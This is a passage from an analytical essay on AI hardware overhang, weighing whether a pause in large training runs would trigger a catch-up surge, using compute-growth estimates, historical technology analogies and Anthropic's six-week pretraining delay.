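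Electricity supply may be harder to expand quickly. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year from 2019 to 2025. If that continues, the largest one in 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. It would contain two million chips and cost about $200 billion, which Carey once assumed was the most the US government could spend. Pilz and colleagues thought the industry could probably supply the chips and the money, but expected power to be the main constraint.

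The largest sites have grown faster than that projection, which had a machine of 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026 and one of a million a year later. Colossus 2 had an estimated 1.5 million by November 2026, although the two counts may define an H100-equivalent slightly differently. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The next increase looks slower. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, and if no larger site opens before then, the record will have grown only about 2.2-fold a year from Colossus 2.

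A developer can get around the limits of one site by splitting a run between several, as Google reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. The sites then have to exchange results over long distances, so slow connections become a problem again, as they were for clusters in 2012. If engineers can keep the delay small, the size of a run depends on the developer's whole fleet. GPT-6 Astra's run needed less than a fifth of the fleet OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

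## Would a pause in AI training lead to a similar surge?

A common argument against pausing AI development is that a pause would build up a hardware overhang. If large training runs stopped while chips kept improving and accumulating, developers could train far larger models as soon as the pause ended. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger illustrates this worry with a five-year worldwide ban that then ends completely. In his scenario, capabilities would rise quickly until they were back on their old trend. Safety researchers would have had less time to study the newest models, and society less time to adapt to them, than if progress had been steady.

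The surge of 2012 to 2018 is only a partial precedent for what might follow a pause. Training compute grew very quickly once researchers learned to use chips that were already plentiful, but the games market, not AI, had made them plentiful, and nobody had banned large training runs before 2012.

The argument has a strong form, that an overhang would make a pause harmful, and a weak form, that it would make a pause less helpful than it first appears. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a post on LessWrong, makes this distinction. The weak form requires only a little catch-up growth. The strong form requires the faster progress after a pause to do more harm than the extra time did good, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

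### How today differs from 2012

If every neural network researcher had stopped work in 2012, it would have had little effect on Nvidia, because gamers bought most of its chips. AI is now one of the main markets for GPUs and the only market for TPUs, so Heninger expects that restricting AI would slow progress in both kinds of chip.

How much a pause would slow them depends on what it covers. If companies could still sell access to existing models, they would have plenty of use for their chips. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to process them. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* to slow AI by moving chips to this kind of work. In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute used to make models more capable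 from 64% to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. No additional chips sit idle, but the company could later reverse the shift and more than triple its research compute, so chips that are in use can form an overhang too.

However, investors are also counting on future customers. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. It attributes the fall in AI stocks in October 2026 to this gap. If investors are already this nervous, a pause of uncertain length would probably lead them to cut chip orders.

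There is also less room for a jump than in 2012, when Titan could have handled a training run 17,000 times the size of AlexNet's. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's whole fleet could have handled a run only five or six times as large as GPT-6 Astra's, and all the AI chips then running in the world could have handled one 50 times as large. OpenAI's yearly compute budget would allow a run about 25 times as large.

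Unlike researchers in 2012, AI developers already know how to use large clusters. After 2012, researchers needed four or five years to learn to use thousands of chips, even for work that divided easily. Developers now train on the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of H100s. Some engineers might leave during a pause, but the software would still exist, so a developer could put new chips to work almost immediately. The gap between the compute available and the compute used in training would be much smaller than in 2012 and could close much faster.

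### A two-year pause

Suppose every developer stops large training runs for two years after GPT-6 Astra's 10^27 FLOP run, and all the restrictions end on the same day. Suppose also that no chips wear out, and that the next large run could use the same share of the world's AI chips as GPT-6 Astra's for the same length of time. The gap in compute between the two runs would then be the factor by which the world's stock of AI computing power grew during the pause.

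The stock of AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Two more years at that rate would give a gap of about 11-fold (3.3²). A slower case uses the 2.5-fold yearly growth in newly sold chips reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

If investment stalls, the gap depends on how far spending falls. The stock tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the computing power at the end of that year was new. If buyers kept spending the same amount, and each dollar bought 1.49 times as much computation every year, the stock would grow by a factor of:

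1 + (2/3) × 1.49 + (2/3) × 1.49² ≈ 3.5

The gap closes when the largest run regains its old share of the stock. In the table, the stock grows 2.5-fold a year after the pause. The surge's pace is 5.8-fold a year, the rate of growth from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101. The last column assumes that developers already know how to use the chips and scale up tenfold every six months, which leaves time for a three-month run and some preparation.

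| Chips during the pause | Gap after two years | Time to close at the surge's pace | Time to close at tenfold every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock grows 3.3-fold a year | 11 times | 2.8 years | 8 months |
| Stock grows 2.5-fold a year | 6.3 times | 2.2 years | 6 months |
| Spending stays flat | 3.5 times | 1.5 years | 4 months |
| Spending falls by 80% | 1.5 times | 6 months | 1 month |
| Nobody buys chips | None | – | – |

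A repeat of the 2012–2018 pace would barely stand out today, because training compute already grows about fivefold a year. The last column shows the worrying case, which has no precedent in the surge because researchers then had to work out how to use the chips as they went along.

Even in the first row, the pause would have left the largest run below the old trend. Without the pause, fivefold yearly growth would have made that run 25 times larger after two years. An 11-fold jump reaches less than half that size. To return to the old trend at once, a developer would have to give the run more than twice its former share of the chips.

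Much larger gaps come from optimistic assumptions about chips. A commenter on the LessWrong post about overhang risk imagined a three-year pause after which a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power, assuming three new generations of gaming card, each four times as good as the last. At Epoch AI's rate of 1.49-fold a year, it would buy 3.3 times as much.

Better training methods could matter as much as the chips. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, as Epoch AI assumed in its work on the length of training runs, they would improve ninefold in two years. This concern came up in December 2026, after OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. Kaplan replied that such limits had drawbacks. One, as Lorica (2026) summarises it in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*,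 is that laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

Larsen and colleagues call this an algorithmic overhang. They add that unused methods could leak or be stolen, which would speed up other developers. They would still support the limits, preferably alongside restrictions on algorithmic research. The factor of nine is probably too high for a real pause, though, because some improvements only help larger models, and researchers could not test those until the pause ended.

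### Would developers catch up?

The worked example shows what developers could do with the chips, but not whether the resulting AI models would be as good as if there had been no pause. That is the main question in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, where Stein-Perlman contrasts two simple models of progress. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and developers jump back to it when the pause ends. In the other, they resume at the old rate, so a two-year pause delays everything by two years. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere between them but does not know where.

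One approach is to ask how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of that size in 2018. Stein-Perlman thinks developers learn from each step, so a 10^28 FLOP run would go better for a team that had done a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier. Both sizes were hypothetical in 2023. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 10^27 FLOP, and the first row of the table leads to 10^28.

A pause would also interrupt the cycle in which revenue from better models funds larger training runs. Better models attract researchers, speed up their work and generate useful data, and losing these benefits during a pause would make a full catch-up less likely. These effects seem stronger now than when Stein-Perlman wrote, given how closely developers' borrowing and chip orders depend on their revenue.

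This matters only if the restriction ends abruptly or developers find a way round it. A limit could expire, a court could strike it down, or a government alarmed by a rival country's progress could drop it. Stein-Perlman therefore suggests planning for what comes after a ceiling on training compute, for instance by raising the ceiling gradually. In the example, a ceiling that rose tenfold a year would spread the largest jump over more than a year, if governments could hold to it.

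### Overhangs in other technologies

To find out whether catch-up growth is common, Heninger looked at several hundred graphs of technological progress, from a database with 135 entries and 21 case studies of sudden advances, and found no clear example of an overhang. An overhang would show up as a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, and then rapid growth because inputs had improved during the pause.

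The land speed record came closest to a surge after a pause. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. Jet engines had been developed in the meantime, and the record then rose very fast for two years, though not quite to its old trend. Few people had much reason to spend money on record-breaking cars, so the long wait for a jet-powered one may be weak evidence about an industry as rich as AI.

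Optical cables fit the predicted curve best, because their performance stalled and then jumped back to its trend. But the cause came from the technology itself, as one new generation of cables needed three changes to work together, while most generations had needed one. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast growth as each design reached its limits and a new one replaced it.

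Bans gave no clearer support for such a surge. Heninger could not find comparable figures for the cost of making alcohol before and after Prohibition, the American ban of 1920 to 1933. But people drank less afterwards than before, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Supporters of nuclear power hope that lighter regulation would return construction costs to 1960s levels, but they do not expect costs to fall to where that decade's downward trend would have taken them by now.

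A follow-up in the LessWrong comments on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked at the tonnage of navies from 1865 to 2011. The US navy, and perhaps the Italian navy, seemed to show an overhang between the world wars, but the navies of the other great powers did not.

Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift bans completely. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later, and the rules are still tighter than they were before it. Investors and skilled workers also leave a field that might be banned again, and the workers are slow to return.

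Heninger accepts that an overhang is plausible but concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause. The evidence comes from several hundred graphs, but very few of them include an outside interruption that later ended completely, so the relevant sample is small. A commenter on AI Impacts' blog also objected that most technologies may be held back by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be held back by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The 2012–2018 surge gives this objection some support, because it is a clear case of a technology growing fast on inputs that another industry had developed. However, it would not have passed Heninger's test, because it followed no outside pause.

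### The argument for racing ahead

Some people have used overhang, in the older sense that concerns running AI systems, as a reason to develop AI as fast as possible. They argue that if the smartest AIs always needed a large share of the world's computers to run, no single breakthrough could suddenly produce thousands of them, and society would have time to adapt.

*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this argument for three reasons. First, intelligence may have thresholds. An AI that needed much of the world's hardware might discover algorithms and chip designs that let thousands of faster AIs run on that hardware. The page notes that a human body uses about as much power as a large light bulb, so it should be possible to make AI much more efficient. Second, training can take far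 more hardware than running the finished model, so when training ends, the same chips can run many copies. Finally, building AIs sooner does not help solve the problem of making them care about what their designers intend.

The point about training is the most solid, because it depends only on the difference between two known costs. It also means that racing ahead would not remove the overhang. The threshold argument relies on an analogy with human evolution and is harder to assess. According to the page, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited overhang as a reason for moving fast in 2023 and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. That is a fair criticism of Altman's consistency, but people can worry about a pause without wanting a race.

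### Anthropic's six-week delay

AI developers have recently delayed or paused training on their own, but only briefly. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2018 analysis and now runs Anthropic, announced in November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused its model training earlier in the year after a security breach.

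The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay a day after the announcement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that it would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group considers a slight underestimate. In the model, about 94% of the delay therefore does not carry over to dangerous capabilities. Catch-up growth could explain this, or the start of pretraining may not have been what limited progress, since Anthropic's other research continued. The estimate alone does not show which explanation is right. The following day, Larsen and colleagues explicitly discussed catch-up when they modelled several proposals for slowing AI, but those proposals involved lasting limits on the industry rather than one company's delay.

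Anthropic's experience is unlikely to show whether a pause leads to a surge. The world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.5- to 3.3-fold a year, which is only 11 to 15% in six weeks. Outside estimates of a single training run can easily be wrong by more than that, so outsiders could not detect any catch-up in the size of Anthropic's next run.
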